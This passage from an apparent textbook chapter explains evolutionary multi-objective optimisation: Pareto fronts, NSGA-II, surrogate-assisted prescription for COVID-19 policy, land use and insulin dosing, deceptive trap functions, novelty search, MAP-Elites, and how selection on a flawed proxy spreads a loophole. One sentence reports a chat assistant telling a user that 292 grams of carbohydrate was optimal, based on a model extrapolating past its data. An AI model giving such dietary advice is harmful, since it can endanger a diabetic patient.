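Georgiev and colleagues faced this choice in a problem about how high the tallest peak of a wave pattern on a sphere is compared with the pattern's typical height. Finding the tallest peak takes a lot of computation, so at first they used a different quantity, based on the average of the fourth power of the height, which they could calculate exactly from known formulas. That quantity can never be larger than the peak, so a pattern with a high value must have a high peak, but one with a low value might still have a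 tall, narrow peak that only that computation would find.

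## Tuning policies with several objectives and a learned model of outcomes

An algorithm that keeps money and injuries as separate objectives needs a way to compare plans without adding the two together. Most such algorithms use Pareto dominance, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Here are four policies open to the town:

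| Policy | Measures bought | Cost | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D | 10 | 35 |
| 2 | A, B | 9 | 32 |
| 3 | B | 5 | 18 |
| 4 | C, D | 9 | 29 |

Policy 2 dominates policy 4 because it costs the same and prevents three more injuries. In every other pair, the policy that prevents more injuries also costs more. A council that cares only about cost and injuries therefore has no reason to choose policy 4, whatever it thinks a prevented injury is worth, but it could reasonably choose any of the other three.

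The candidates that no other candidate dominates make up the Pareto front. Within the town's budget, the front has eleven trade-offs, one for each level of spending from 0 to 10 units. Raising spending from 6 units to 7 prevents two more injuries, while raising it from 8 to 9 prevents six more. The council can decide after seeing these figures instead of fixing a weight beforehand. A weighted sum would also have hidden most of the options, because only four of the eleven can come first, whatever the weights. For example, buying D alone prevents 21 injuries for 6 units and no plan dominates it, but it never has the best weighted sum.

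### How NSGA-II keeps a spread of trade-offs

The most widely used genetic algorithm for finding a front is NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm, which Deb and three colleagues published in the early 2000s. Each generation goes as follows:

1. Breed as many children as there are parents, and pool the two groups.
2. Put every candidate that nothing in the pool dominates into front 1. Set those aside, put every candidate that nothing remaining dominates into front 2, and continue until the pool is empty.
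3. Fill the next population with front 1, then front 2, and so on, until a front is too large for the places left.
4. Give those places to the members of that front with the largest crowding distance, a measure of how far a candidate is from its neighbours.

In the tournaments that choose parents, the candidate from the lower-numbered front wins, and crowding distance settles ties.

Suppose policies 1 to 4 are the parents and breeding adds policies 5 to 8:

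| Policy | Measures bought | Cost | Injuries prevented | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | 4 | 14 | 1 | infinite |
| 3 | B | 5 | 18 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 6 | D | 6 | 21 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | A, B | 9 | 32 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1 | A, D | 10 | 35 | 1 | infinite |
| 7 | C, G | 5 | 13 | 2 | – |
| 4 | C, D | 9 | 29 | 2 | – |
| 8 | E, G | 9 | 27 | 3 | – |

To find a policy's crowding distance, the algorithm takes the gap between the policy's two neighbours on each objective, divides it by the front's whole range on that objective, and adds the results. Policy 3 lies between policies 5 and 6, which are 2 units of cost apart out of a range of 6, and 7 injuries apart out of a range of 21. Its crowding distance is therefore 1/3 + 1/3, or 0.67. The policies at the two ends get an infinite distance so that the algorithm keeps them. Front 1 has five policies for four places, so the algorithm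 drops policy 3, which has the smallest distance. Policy 3 is no worse than the others, but it is close to policies 5 and 6.

Dominance becomes less useful as the designer adds objectives. If 100 candidates had random, unrelated scores, front 1 would hold about 5 of them with two objectives, about 14 with three, and more than 90 with ten. NSGA-II then selects mostly by crowding distance, and Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, proved that this can work badly with three or more objectives. They used an artificial problem in which every candidate is on the front, so the algorithm only has to spread its population out. NSGA-II still missed a fixed share of the front for an exponentially long time.

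They attribute this to crowding distance treating each objective separately. In one of their examples, a candidate scores 100 on all four objectives, and the other four candidates have scores such as (99, 101, 0, 200) and (0, 200, 101, 99). The first candidate is far from the others, differing from each by 100 on two objectives, but on any single objective its neighbours score 99 and 101. Its crowding distance is therefore only 0.08, the lowest of the five, so it is removed first. This can't happen with two objectives, because sorting undominated candidates by one objective also sorts them by the other, in reverse.

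*Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) reports the same failure on another test problem. With strings of n bits and m objectives, at most 4n + 2m undominated candidates can have a crowding distance above zero. For 100 bits and four objectives, that limit is 408, while the front has 2,601 points. The algorithm discards at random among candidates with zero distance. To address this, NSGA-III replaces crowding distance with a set of reference points, and *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) redefines the distance. These methods cover the front better, but a council would still have to choose among thousands of undominated policies.

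### Learning outcomes from past decisions

The town has an estimate for each measure. Many decision-makers have only a record of what people did and what happened next, and they can't try out thousands of policies on real patients or real countries. Francon, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription*, train a model on such a record and use it to score the candidates. Their method, ESP for short, has two parts:

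```
Predictor:     context and actions  →  outcomes
Prescriptor:   context              →  actions
```

In medicine, the context might be a description of a patient, the actions might be drugs, and the outcomes might be health, side effects and cost. The Predictor is a surrogate model, which estimates an action's outcomes without trying the action in the world. It can be trained on the record because the record includes outcomes. The record doesn't identify which actions would have been best, so a Prescriptor can't be trained to copy them. ESP therefore evolves Prescriptors, usually neural networks, and scores each one by passing its recommended actions through the Predictor. With several objectives, the result is a front of Prescriptors. The designer then applies the best of them in the real world, adds the results to the record, retrains the Predictor and repeats the search.

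Francon and colleagues tested ESP on problems where real trials are easy to run. In one, the best action rose and fell in a wave as the context changed. ESP matched the wave almost exactly after 125 real trials. After 1,000 trials, direct evolution, which uses no Predictor, and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, were both still far from it. In the video game Flappy Bird, ESP needed about 80,000 games to find a policy that steered the bird through every course. Direct evolution never found one, even in a run about ten times as long. Francon and colleagues think the Predictor smoothed out irregularities in the game's scores that had trapped direct evolution.

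The real trials show whether the Predictor was right. *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, 2020) describes a search for ways to grow tastier basil. The team grew plants under a few hundred lighting recipes, trained a surrogate on the results, used it to score about a million more recipes, and then grew the best ones. They had limited light to 18 hours a day, and the best recipes were all at that limit. When they removed it, the search found even better recipes with the lights on for 24 hours. A national policy is much harder to check than a basil recipe, which can be tested by growing the plants.

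### COVID-19 restrictions, 2020

Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020), in *From Prediction to Prescription*, used ESP to search for ways of controlling COVID-19 with fewer restrictions. Their data came from Oxford University's tracker of government responses, which graded eight kinds of restriction, such as school closures and travel bans, on scales from 0 to a maximum of 2, 3 or 4, depending on the restriction. The Predictor was a recurrent neural network, which is suited to sequences. It predicted the next day's case growth from the previous 21 days of case growth and restrictions, and made longer forecasts by using its own predictions as input.

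The team trained the model on data up to 6 May 2020 and tested its forecasts for the next 14 days in the 20 countries with the most cases. Its forecasts of a country's total new cases were off by 42% on average, compared with 64% for the best of the four baselines, a linear model, and 247% for an ordinary neural network.

Each Prescriptor took in 21 days of case data and returned a level for each of the eight restrictions. NSGA-II minimised predicted new cases and stringency, both averaged over 180 days and 20 countries. Stringency is the sum of the eight levels and served as a proxy for economic cost. The search therefore relied on forecasts nearly 13 times as long as the ones the team had checked. A population of 250 evolved for 110 generations, which took about 72 hours on one machine.

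The Prescriptor at one end of the front imposed every restriction in full, and the one at the other end lifted them all, which led to a predicted explosion of cases. For Italy in May 2020, a Prescriptor in the middle lifted most restrictions but kept schools and workplaces closed. The same pattern appeared in several countries. Some Prescriptors also alternated between opening and partly closing workplaces from week to week, which the team took as a hint that part-time opening might work.

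The baselines tested only the forecasts. To judge the Prescriptors, the team looked at what the Predictor would have forecast for earlier dates. One Prescriptor would have closed British schools on 16 March, and the Predictor forecast far fewer cases as a result. But for Italy on the same date, the Predictor forecast far fewer cases under lockdown than the country had. Miikkulainen and colleagues suggest that Italians may have followed the rules less strictly then, or that the population was older and more susceptible. Of the two forecasts, the team could compare only the Italian one with real events, and it was badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt the British one.

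### Land use, 2023

Young, Francon and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution*, looked for ways to cut carbon emissions while changing as little land as possible. Their data divide the world into cells a quarter of a degree wide and give each cell's yearly share of forest, crops, pasture and other uses. A simulation called BLUE calculated the long-term emissions from each past change. BLUE was too slow to score every candidate, so the team trained a model, the Predictor, to approximate its results.

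They compared three kinds of Predictor on data from 2012 to 2021. Worldwide, the average error was 0.045 tonnes of carbon per hectare for a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, 0.050 for a neural network, and 0.074 for a linear model. The team chose the neural network over the slightly more accurate random forest because the Predictor had to give sensible estimates for large changes in land use, which many Prescriptors recommend. Such changes are rare in the historical data, and the random forest predicted small effects for all of them.

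Each Prescriptor took a cell's location, area and current land use, along with the year, and recommended new shares for five types of land. It could not change cities or primary vegetation, such as untouched rainforest. The team evolved 100 Prescriptors for 100 generations. They placed two trained networks in the first population, one that recommended no change and one that recommended as much new forest as possible. Without these two networks, even ten runs combined failed to find the half of the front with the smaller changes, which are the most realistic.

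The baselines were two simple rules that converted land to forest up to a set limit. The "even" rule took the same proportion from every type of land, while the "perfect" rule started with the type for which the linear model predicted the greatest saving. The team compared whole fronts by hypervolume, the share of the possible outcomes that a front dominates, and also compared one policy of each kind from the middle of the range:

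| Method | Hypervolume | Land changed | Predicted emissions (tonnes of carbon per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Prescriptors | 0.616 | 19.7% | −18 |
| "Perfect" rule | 0.566 | 19.8% | −14 |
| "Even" rule | 0.512 | 19.8% | −12 |

The simple rules did slightly better when little land changed, and all three methods performed about the same when nearly all of it changed. Between these extremes, the evolved Prescriptor did clearly better on average, but it beat the "perfect" rule on both objectives in only one of 24,204 test cells. Its average was better because it made large changes in a few places where they saved the most carbon.

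The emissions in the table are the Predictor's estimates, since nobody had made these changes. The search optimised the Prescriptors against that same Predictor, so some of their lead may come from its mistakes. Running BLUE on a few of the chosen policies would show how much.

### Objectives missing from the front

All three methods recommended turning cropland into forest more than any other change. Food production wasn't an objective, so the search didn't penalize policies for reducing it. Young and colleagues then ran the search again with the loss of cropland as a third objective, and some of the new Prescriptors beat the "perfect" rule on all three objectives. The one they examined spared some cropland by removing more pasture, which also produces food but whose loss no objective penalized.

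A Pareto front shows trade-offs only among the objectives someone listed. A planner can see dozens of choices between carbon and land without learning how any of them would affect the milk supply or who would have to give up a farm. Who loses a farm matters here because the evolved Prescriptor did well by concentrating its changes in a few places, which an average over all cells does not show.

The listed objectives can also be poor measures of what people want. The share of land changed counts a hectare of productive farmland the same as a hectare of dry range. Young and colleagues suggest replacing this measure with costs specific to each region and type of conversion.

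Stringency has a similar problem. Limiting gatherings to ten people adds 4 points, closing all but essential workplaces adds 3, and closing public transport adds 2. Those figures reflect how many levels the Oxford researchers defined for each restriction, not how much it costs the economy. With a front, the team did not have to choose a weight between cases and stringency, but stringency is itself a weighted sum, with equal weights on its eight parts. If closing workplaces costs the economy far more than limiting gatherings, the few points it adds may help explain why so many Prescriptors relied on it. Miikkulainen and colleagues acknowledge that stringency is only approximate and propose using unemployment or consumer spending instead. They also predicted cases instead of deaths because case numbers were larger and smoother, although they note that people generally consider death figures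 more reliable.

Objectives that omit later effects can favor dangerous policies. *Optimizing the Design of an Artificial Pancreas to Improve Diabetes Management* (Khanna, Francon and Miikkulainen, 2024) trained a Predictor on 729 hourly records from one patient. It then evolved Prescriptors to keep blood glucose near the middle of the healthy range over the next hour while injecting as little insulin as possible. The Prescriptors recommended eating no carbohydrates and raising the steady flow of insulin from the patient's pump. This scored well because glucose doesn't fall far within an hour, but over a longer period it could push glucose dangerously low. Khanna and colleagues call this a creative solution for the short term and expect longer evaluations to produce different strategies.

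### Policies that the Predictor overrates

A search picks the policies with the best predictions, and some of those predictions are best because of the Predictor's errors. Suppose 1,000 policies would each prevent exactly 30 injuries, and the Predictor's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The highest prediction will be about 46. With a million such policies, it will be about 54. Scoring the top policy again doesn't help, because the Predictor gives the same answer every time. A genetic algorithm can make this worse by breeding from an overrated policy, since the new policies may be overrated for the same reason.

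The risk is greatest for actions unlike any in the data. The diabetes Predictor had an average error of only 0.54 on held-out records, while the patient's glucose was on average 29 away from the target. But the records contained no hour with more than 112 grams of carbohydrate. When Khanna and colleagues let Prescriptors recommend up to 300 grams, and much more insulin than the patient had ever received, the predicted results improved. They took this as a sign of new and better ways to manage diabetes. However, the Predictor was a random forest, which treats any value beyond the range of its data like the value at the edge, so the improvement was not evidence that the larger amounts were better. A chat assistant built on the same models gave a user 292 grams as the optimal intake.

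Some errors do no harm because the search cannot use them. The land-use Predictor greatly overestimated how much carbon planting crops would release in deserts such as Australia's Great Victoria Desert, but those areas are almost entirely primary vegetation, which the Prescriptors could not change.

Records of past decisions are another source of error, because what followed an action may not have been its effect. Suppose a government closes schools in the same week that frightened people stop going out. Cases then fall for both reasons, but the Predictor may attribute the whole fall to the school closure. A Prescriptor that only closes schools will then get a good score for a fall that closures alone wouldn't produce. More records of the same kind would not correct the mistake if closures and fear usually coincided.

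Miikkulainen and colleagues designed their Predictor so that stricter measures could never increase predicted growth. Without this constraint, it might have learned from the raw data that lockdowns spread disease, because governments impose them during outbreaks. The constraint doesn't ensure that the size of each effect is right. The land-use study is less exposed to this problem because BLUE calculates emissions directly from changes in land. But its Predictor can still approximate BLUE poorly, and BLUE's own estimates can be wrong.

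### Uncertainty, retraining and human editing

One safeguard is to estimate how far off each prediction might be. For the COVID-19 study, the team did this by training a separate statistical model, called RIO, on the Predictor's past errors. RIO's 95% ranges contained 92.9% of the held-out values, which is close to the intended 95%. But the test was easy, because it used the 17 countries, out of the 30 most affected, where the Predictor was already most accurate. It also left out extreme values, drew its test days at random from the same period as the training data, and checked predictions only one day ahead.

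RIO's uncertainty ranges widened greatly for Prescriptors that lifted most restrictions, because few countries had done so yet, and the team advised readers to treat those forecasts as indicative only. However, the search did not use the ranges, so two Prescriptors with the same predicted cases got the same score even if one prediction was much less certain. Miikkulainen and colleagues left favouring the safer one to later work.

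Researchers can also change the evaluator and check whether the evolved policies still outperform the alternatives. *EVOL* (2026) evolved policies for choosing what a student should study next, using a simulated student who always answered correctly if the estimated chance of doing so was above 50%. The policies might have exploited that cut-off, but they still beat all seven rival methods when the simulated students answered at random according to that chance, or made slips and lucky guesses. This is good evidence that the policies didn't depend on the cut-off. It doesn't show whether the estimated chances were accurate, because every version of the simulation used them.

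Retraining on real results is a stronger remedy. Francon and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate can create false optima that mislead the search, and they rely on alternating between the Predictor and real trials to correct this. If a Prescriptor exploits an error in the Predictor, the next trial exposes it, and the new data help correct it. Searching less intensively between trials may also help. *An Evolutionary Algorithm Assisted by an Ensemble of Pareto-Optimal Surrogate Models* (2026) got better results from using its surrogates to screen new candidates than from optimising hard against them, and attributes this to the more varied data that screening produced.

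The COVID-19 study had no real trials, because no government was applying the Prescriptors. New data would still come in on the policies governments chose on their own, but would provide little evidence about an unusual policy that nobody had tried.

A more recent project instead retrains its Predictor on results from a detailed simulator. *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems* (2025) describes a competition entry for controlling chlorine in drinking water. Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) develop the method further in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*. Their controllers use readings from 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters to set how much chlorine is injected at five stations. The Predictor approximates EPANET, an accurate but slow simulator of water networks.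 After each round of evolution, the team runs the best controllers in EPANET and retrains the Predictor on the results. The finished controllers outperformed PPO, and the team checked them in EPANET, so the comparison doesn't depend on the Predictor alone.

NSGA-II minimised four quantities in that project: breaches of the chlorine limits, total chlorine used, unevenness across the network, and sudden changes in dosing. It did not minimise the risk of infection, which is the reason for adding chlorine. That risk depends on contamination at random times and places, so the team could not calculate it exactly at each step and measured it at the end instead. They could use that measurement to reject a dangerous controller, but not to guide the search toward a safer one. The weaknesses that Zheng and Doerr found in crowding distance also matter with four objectives.

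People can correct some of the search's omissions. The land-use demonstration lets a planner change a recommendation and see new predictions at once, and Miikkulainen and colleagues planned the same feature for COVID-19. A planner who knows that a region needs its pasture can restore it, and so account for an objective the designers left out. Editing helps less when the Predictor is faulty, because the same Predictor scores the edited version, so anyone who distrusts a forecast needs evidence from another source.

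Young and colleagues report that tools from the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, held in 2020 and 2021, informed decisions about a surge of COVID-19 in Valencia and the reopening of schools in Iceland. The competitors predicted outcomes and then prescribed actions, as ESP does, but they used several techniques, so this isn't direct evidence for evolutionary search. Young and colleagues give no measure of how those decisions turned out, and they describe their own land-use system as a proof of concept that needs finer data before planners could rely on it.

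## When an accurate cost function still misleads the search

Suppose the designer of the parcel robot scores each controller only by how close the robot finishes to the door. That function describes success accurately, because a robot that reaches the door outscores all the others. But once a population has evolved to drive into the dead end behind the door, later generations tend to keep doing so, since a controller that starts to back out scores worse than its parents. Researchers call a problem deceptive when, as here, the function ranks the final goal correctly but small improvements in score lead away from it.

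Vié and colleagues compare the population to hikers looking for the highest mountain in a country, each of whom can see only the ground nearby. A hiker on top of a low hill has reached a local optimum, where every short step leads down. Measuring the heights more accurately would not help, because the measurements are already correct.

### A trap made of five bits

The standard test case is the trap function, which *Multiobjective hBOA, Clustering, and Scalability* credits to Ackley (1987) and to Deb and Goldberg (1991). In its five-bit form, a string of all ones scores 5, and any other string scores 4 minus its number of ones:

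| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Strings of this kind | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

In a population of 00001, 10100, 11010 and 11110, the last string is one flip away from the best answer, 11111, but it scores 0 and is the least likely to breed. Each mutation from 1 to 0 adds a point, so selection soon fills the population with 00000, which scores 4. Any single flip from there loses a point. Reaching 11111 takes five flips at once, which happens to one child in ten billion at a mutation rate of 1% per bit.

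Combining good partial patterns doesn't help either, because the averages in the schema theorem are also higher for patterns of zeros. Strings that begin with 0 score 2 on average, and strings that begin with 1 score 1.375. Even with four bits fixed, `0000*` averages 3.5 and `1111*` only 2.5. *iBOA* (2008) describes statistics of lower order as misleading, so a search has to treat all five bits as a unit.

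A single trap is easy to solve by chance, because a random initial population of 100 strings has a 96% chance of containing 11111. Researchers therefore join many traps. With 20 of them, the string is 100 bits long, all ones scores 100, all zeros scores 80, and there are 1,048,575 local optima besides the global optimum. *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* reports that genetic algorithms almost always converge to the wrong answer on such functions unless they identify the blocks and keep them whole.

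The same paper describes these functions as adversarial designs, meant to test an algorithm as severely as possible. They prove that deception is possible but don't show how common it is. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* treats deception as one of several independent causes of failure, while Whitley concluded in 1991 that only problems with some deception are challenging. Part of the disagreement is over what "deceptive" means. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their definition can be applied to problems that nobody could analyse bit by bit, but it labels the failure without explaining its cause.

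### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer must first push both fingers further in, and a score for how far apart the fingers are would penalise that move. A designer who knows about the push can give partial credit for it, but in an ambitious problem, perhaps nobody knows which intermediate steps are needed.

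Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal when choosing parents and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, it might be the position where the robot finished. The program then calculates each candidate's novelty:

```
novelty(x)  =  (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k
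```

Here d₁ to dₖ are the distances from x's descriptor to its k nearest neighbours, and the designer sets k by experiment. With k = 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2. A robot alone in a far corner, with neighbours 10, 14 and 18 units away, scores 14.

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past candidates. Any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive permanently, so a robot scores lower for finishing in a corner that others have already reached. This discourages the population from returning to earlier behaviours. Selection, crossover and mutation work as before.

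The program still uses the objective to check whether each candidate has reached the goal, and stops when one has. The designer must therefore be able to recognise success, but doesn't have to decide what counts as getting closer.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots with six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that indicated the direction of the goal. They evolved the controllers with NEAT, a method that starts from small neural networks and adds nodes and connections over the generations. One version scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal, a second by how novel its finishing position was, and a third at random, as a control. All other settings were the same. A run could test up to 250,000 controllers and succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the goal.

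| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

(A later passage in the paper gives 4 of 40 for closeness on the hard maze, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

Both mazes have dead ends that lead towards the goal, but in the hard one a robot must first pass through areas with much lower scores. Selecting for closeness worked no better there than selecting at random. On the medium maze, selecting for closeness always succeeded, but it took 56,334 evaluations on average, compared with 18,274 when selecting for novelty. A shortage of ordinary diversity can't explain the failures, because NEAT already protects unusual networks from competition with the rest.

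In the second test, a two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, controllers evolved for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those evolved for distance. The best novelty controller walked 13.7 metres, and the best distance controller walked 6.8. More than 40% of the distance runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, as one would expect if a long lunge scores better than a clumsy first attempt at walking.

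These results come from two tasks, and the authors designed the hard maze to be deceptive. They say it would be wrong to conclude that novelty search is better in general. Novelty search also doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one. They cite a replication of the maze experiment in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones. Recent methods, such as the one in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026), also combine novelty with fitness.

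### Keeping the best candidate of every kind

Quality-diversity search keeps the objective but limits who competes with whom. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in full. The designer chooses a score and a few features of interest, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the features into a grid. The algorithm looks for the best-scoring candidate in each cell:

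```
place a batch of random candidates in the grid
repeat:
    choose an occupied cell at random
    make an altered copy of its candidate
    measure the child's score and its features
    if the child's cell is empty, or its occupant scores lower:
        put the child in that cell
return the whole grid
```

This solves the five-bit trap easily if each cell holds strings with the same number of ones. The string 11110 still scores 0, but it competes only with other strings that have four ones, so one of them always survives. Flipping its only zero then produces 11111. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) proves that a simple version of the algorithm finds the best string for any score that depends only on the number of ones. For strings of n bits, the expected number of evaluations grows no faster than n² log n. The proof covers a single trap of any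 length, but not twenty short traps joined together, because their total score also depends on where the ones are.

Mouret and Clune found a similar advantage in evolving neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Their grid had 512 levels of connection cost and 512 levels of modularity, which measures how far a network divides into separate parts. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells than a conventional evolutionary algorithm and also found better networks overall, although the conventional algorithm was looking only for the best one. Good networks often had ancestors in several distant regions of the grid, so mediocre networks in one region had led to good ones elsewhere. The paper was a preliminary draft, and Mouret and Clune said they would redo every experiment before final publication.

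The grid also helps a designer who isn't sure what to ask for. In earlier work on soft robots, Clune and others had wanted designs that used more of a stiff, bone-like material. They could have added a reward for it, but the evolved designs might then have used too much, and Mouret and Clune remark that it is hard to know in advance how much to encourage. If one axis of the grid is the amount of bone, the designer sees the best robot at each level and doesn't need to reward bone.

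The town could do the same with the number of measures in a plan. These are the best plans within its budget of 10 units:

| Number of measures | Best plan | Cost | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | 7 | 22 |
| 2 | A, D | 10 | 35 |
| 3 | A, B, F | 10 | 34 |
| 4 | A, C, F, G | 10 | 29 |

A council nervous about relying on two measures can see that adding a third would mean one more injury a year. The Pareto front for cost and injuries would have left out the last two plans, because A with D costs the same and prevents more injuries. If D turns out to prevent far fewer injuries than estimated, the council already has the plan it should switch to. According to *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026), this is the general benefit of quality-diversity search, because users can choose afterwards without having turned every preference into an objective.

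Spreading the search across varied designs can produce fewer that perform very well. In *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (2026), adding MAP-Elites quadrupled the share of the grid that the search filled under one encoding. It produced fewer high-performing robots but improved the performance of a wider range of designs.

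### A map of children's days

*Quality Diversity for Reliable Data Driven Time-Use Optimization* (Neumann, Dumuid and colleagues, August 2026) applied MAP-Elites to how children spend their 24 hours. Regression models fitted to data on more than 1,000 Australian children aged 11 and 12 predicted outcomes such as fitness, life satisfaction and school results. One grid divided daily plans by minutes of light activity and minutes of vigorous activity. A child who can't do more vigorous exercise can look up the best plan among those with less, which a single recommended day would not show.

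Neumann and colleagues also recorded how uncertain each prediction was, and the pattern depended on the outcome. The best plans for fitness were in regions where the model was fairly sure of itself, while the best plans for life satisfaction were in regions where it was less certain. They then ran the search again with a penalty for uncertainty:

```
score  =  predicted outcome − 6.36 × uncertainty
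```

In a version with seven activities, the best plan for school results had a predicted score of 580, with an uncertainty of 73. With the penalty, the best plan had a predicted score of 572 and an uncertainty of 65. Any multiplier above about 0.93 would have put the second plan ahead of the first, so the choice between these two didn't depend on the exact figure of 6.36.

The time allocations are more worrying. If the minutes follow the order in which the paper lists the activities, the first plan gives a child ten hours of school activities, over two hours in vehicles and one minute of screen time. The second gives seven hours of school activities and more than three hours in vehicles. No parent wants such a plan, but the score included only the predicted result and its uncertainty. A map makes such plans easier to notice and avoid, provided that a sensible plan has survived in another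 cell.

### Choosing the descriptor

Mouret and Clune say that novelty search does not work well in very large behaviour spaces. The maze experiments help to show what "large" means. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could finish somewhere new every time by wandering off into empty space, without learning to steer. Because of this endless supply of easy, useless novelty, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. But when they kept the walls and recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, performance did not fall significantly. They suggest the long descriptor did little harm because NEAT tries simple networks first, and these rarely produce chaotic routes.

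A more direct problem with grids is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten levels per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models* (2026) notes this weakness and uses distances between candidates instead of a grid.

A more serious objection is that the designer still has to choose the descriptor, and a poor choice can make the search much less effective. In one test, Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal. Robots at the same distance on opposite sides of the goal then counted as identical, and the number of successful runs on the hard maze fell from 39 out of 40 to 11. The original descriptor worked partly because the designers knew that the task was to reach a place.

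The trap is an even plainer case. Suppose someone swaps the meaning of 0 and 1 in the second and fifth positions, so that the best string is now 10110. The string 11110 is one flip away and scores 0. The string 11101 replaces it in the cell for four ones because it scores 2, even though it is three flips from the best. Bossek and Sudholt point out that re-encoding the bits this way invalidates their proof. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) calls the choice of success condition, score and descriptor the main difficulty in designing such algorithms, and says it needs expert input. Part of the work of specifying the objective has therefore moved into choosing the descriptor.

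Choosing a descriptor takes less foresight than specifying a full objective. A designer who suspects that bone matters can make it one axis of a grid without deciding whether more is better or how much speed it is worth. The descriptor can also be crude. Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from two squares by two upwards, and only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. Using a grid that was far too coarse mostly slowed the search, whereas a slightly wrong weight on money can change which plan the town buys.

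This reply is convincing when designers know which features matter but are unsure how much of each they want. It doesn't help with a feature nobody thought of, or with a bad score, because the score still decides which plan wins each cell. If the town counted hospital reports, plans containing H could win cells by reducing the reports. If the council cares which district the injuries happen in, a grid based on the number of measures doesn't help, because plans that protect different districts would compete for the same cell.

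## What selection on an imperfect measure does to a population

Suppose the town can't observe injuries, so it scores each plan by the fall in recorded injuries. Seven of the eight measures reduce records and injuries equally. Measure H, the form that injured people fill in themselves, prevents no injuries. It reduces records by 45 because most people never send the form in. Measure H costs 6 units, so it removes 7.5 records per unit, more than twice as many as any other measure.

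The best plan by this score is A and H, which costs exactly 10 units. It reduces recorded injuries by 59 but actual injuries by only 14, while A and D would have prevented 35. It also does worse than a random choice among the 44 plans, out of 256, that the town can afford, which prevent 19 injuries on average.

The proxy might have looked reasonable beforehand. Across all 256 plans, the fall in records and the fall in injuries have a correlation of 0.66, where 1 means they rise and fall in step and 0 means neither helps predict the other. But among the 44 plans within budget, the correlation is only 0.07, because buying H leaves just 4 units for measures that prevent injuries. A designer who tested the proxy on random plans and ignored the budget would have missed the weaker correlation.

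### How one loophole spreads

The example population of four already contained the loophole. The plan that buys E and H scored 7, the lowest of the four, when the town counted injuries. When the town counts records instead, the plan scores 22 + 45 − 15 = 52, the highest. Its chance of winning a two-way tournament rises from 1/16 to 7/16.

Every affordable plan with H scores at least 45, and no affordable plan without H scores more than 35. In a population of affordable plans, then, a tournament produces a winner without H only if both competitors lack it. If a share p of the population has H, the share after one round of selection is:

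```
p′  =  1 − (1 − p)²
```

Suppose 1% of the population buys A and H, and the rest buys A and D. With selection alone, and no crossover or mutation, the averages change as follows:

| Generation | Share with H | Average fall in recorded injuries | Average fall in actual injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| 3 | 8% | 36.9 | 33.4 |
| 6 | 47% | 46.4 | 25.0 |
| 7 | 72% | 52.4 | 19.8 |
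| 9 | 99% | 58.9 | 14.1 |

Anyone watching only the score would see steady improvement. Under tournament selection, H would spread just as fast if it beat every other plan by only one record.

Rarity doesn't give much protection either. The share of plans using a loophole roughly doubles each generation while it is small, so a loophole that starts ten thousand times rarer spreads only about 13 generations later. Larger tournaments speed this up, and with seven competitors in each, a share of 1% becomes 97% in three generations. A small population can lose the loophole by chance, since a single carrier among 100 plans has a 13% chance of leaving no copies in the first round. Elitism prevents this loss by keeping the carrier, which has the best score.

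### How much true value a half-right measure delivers

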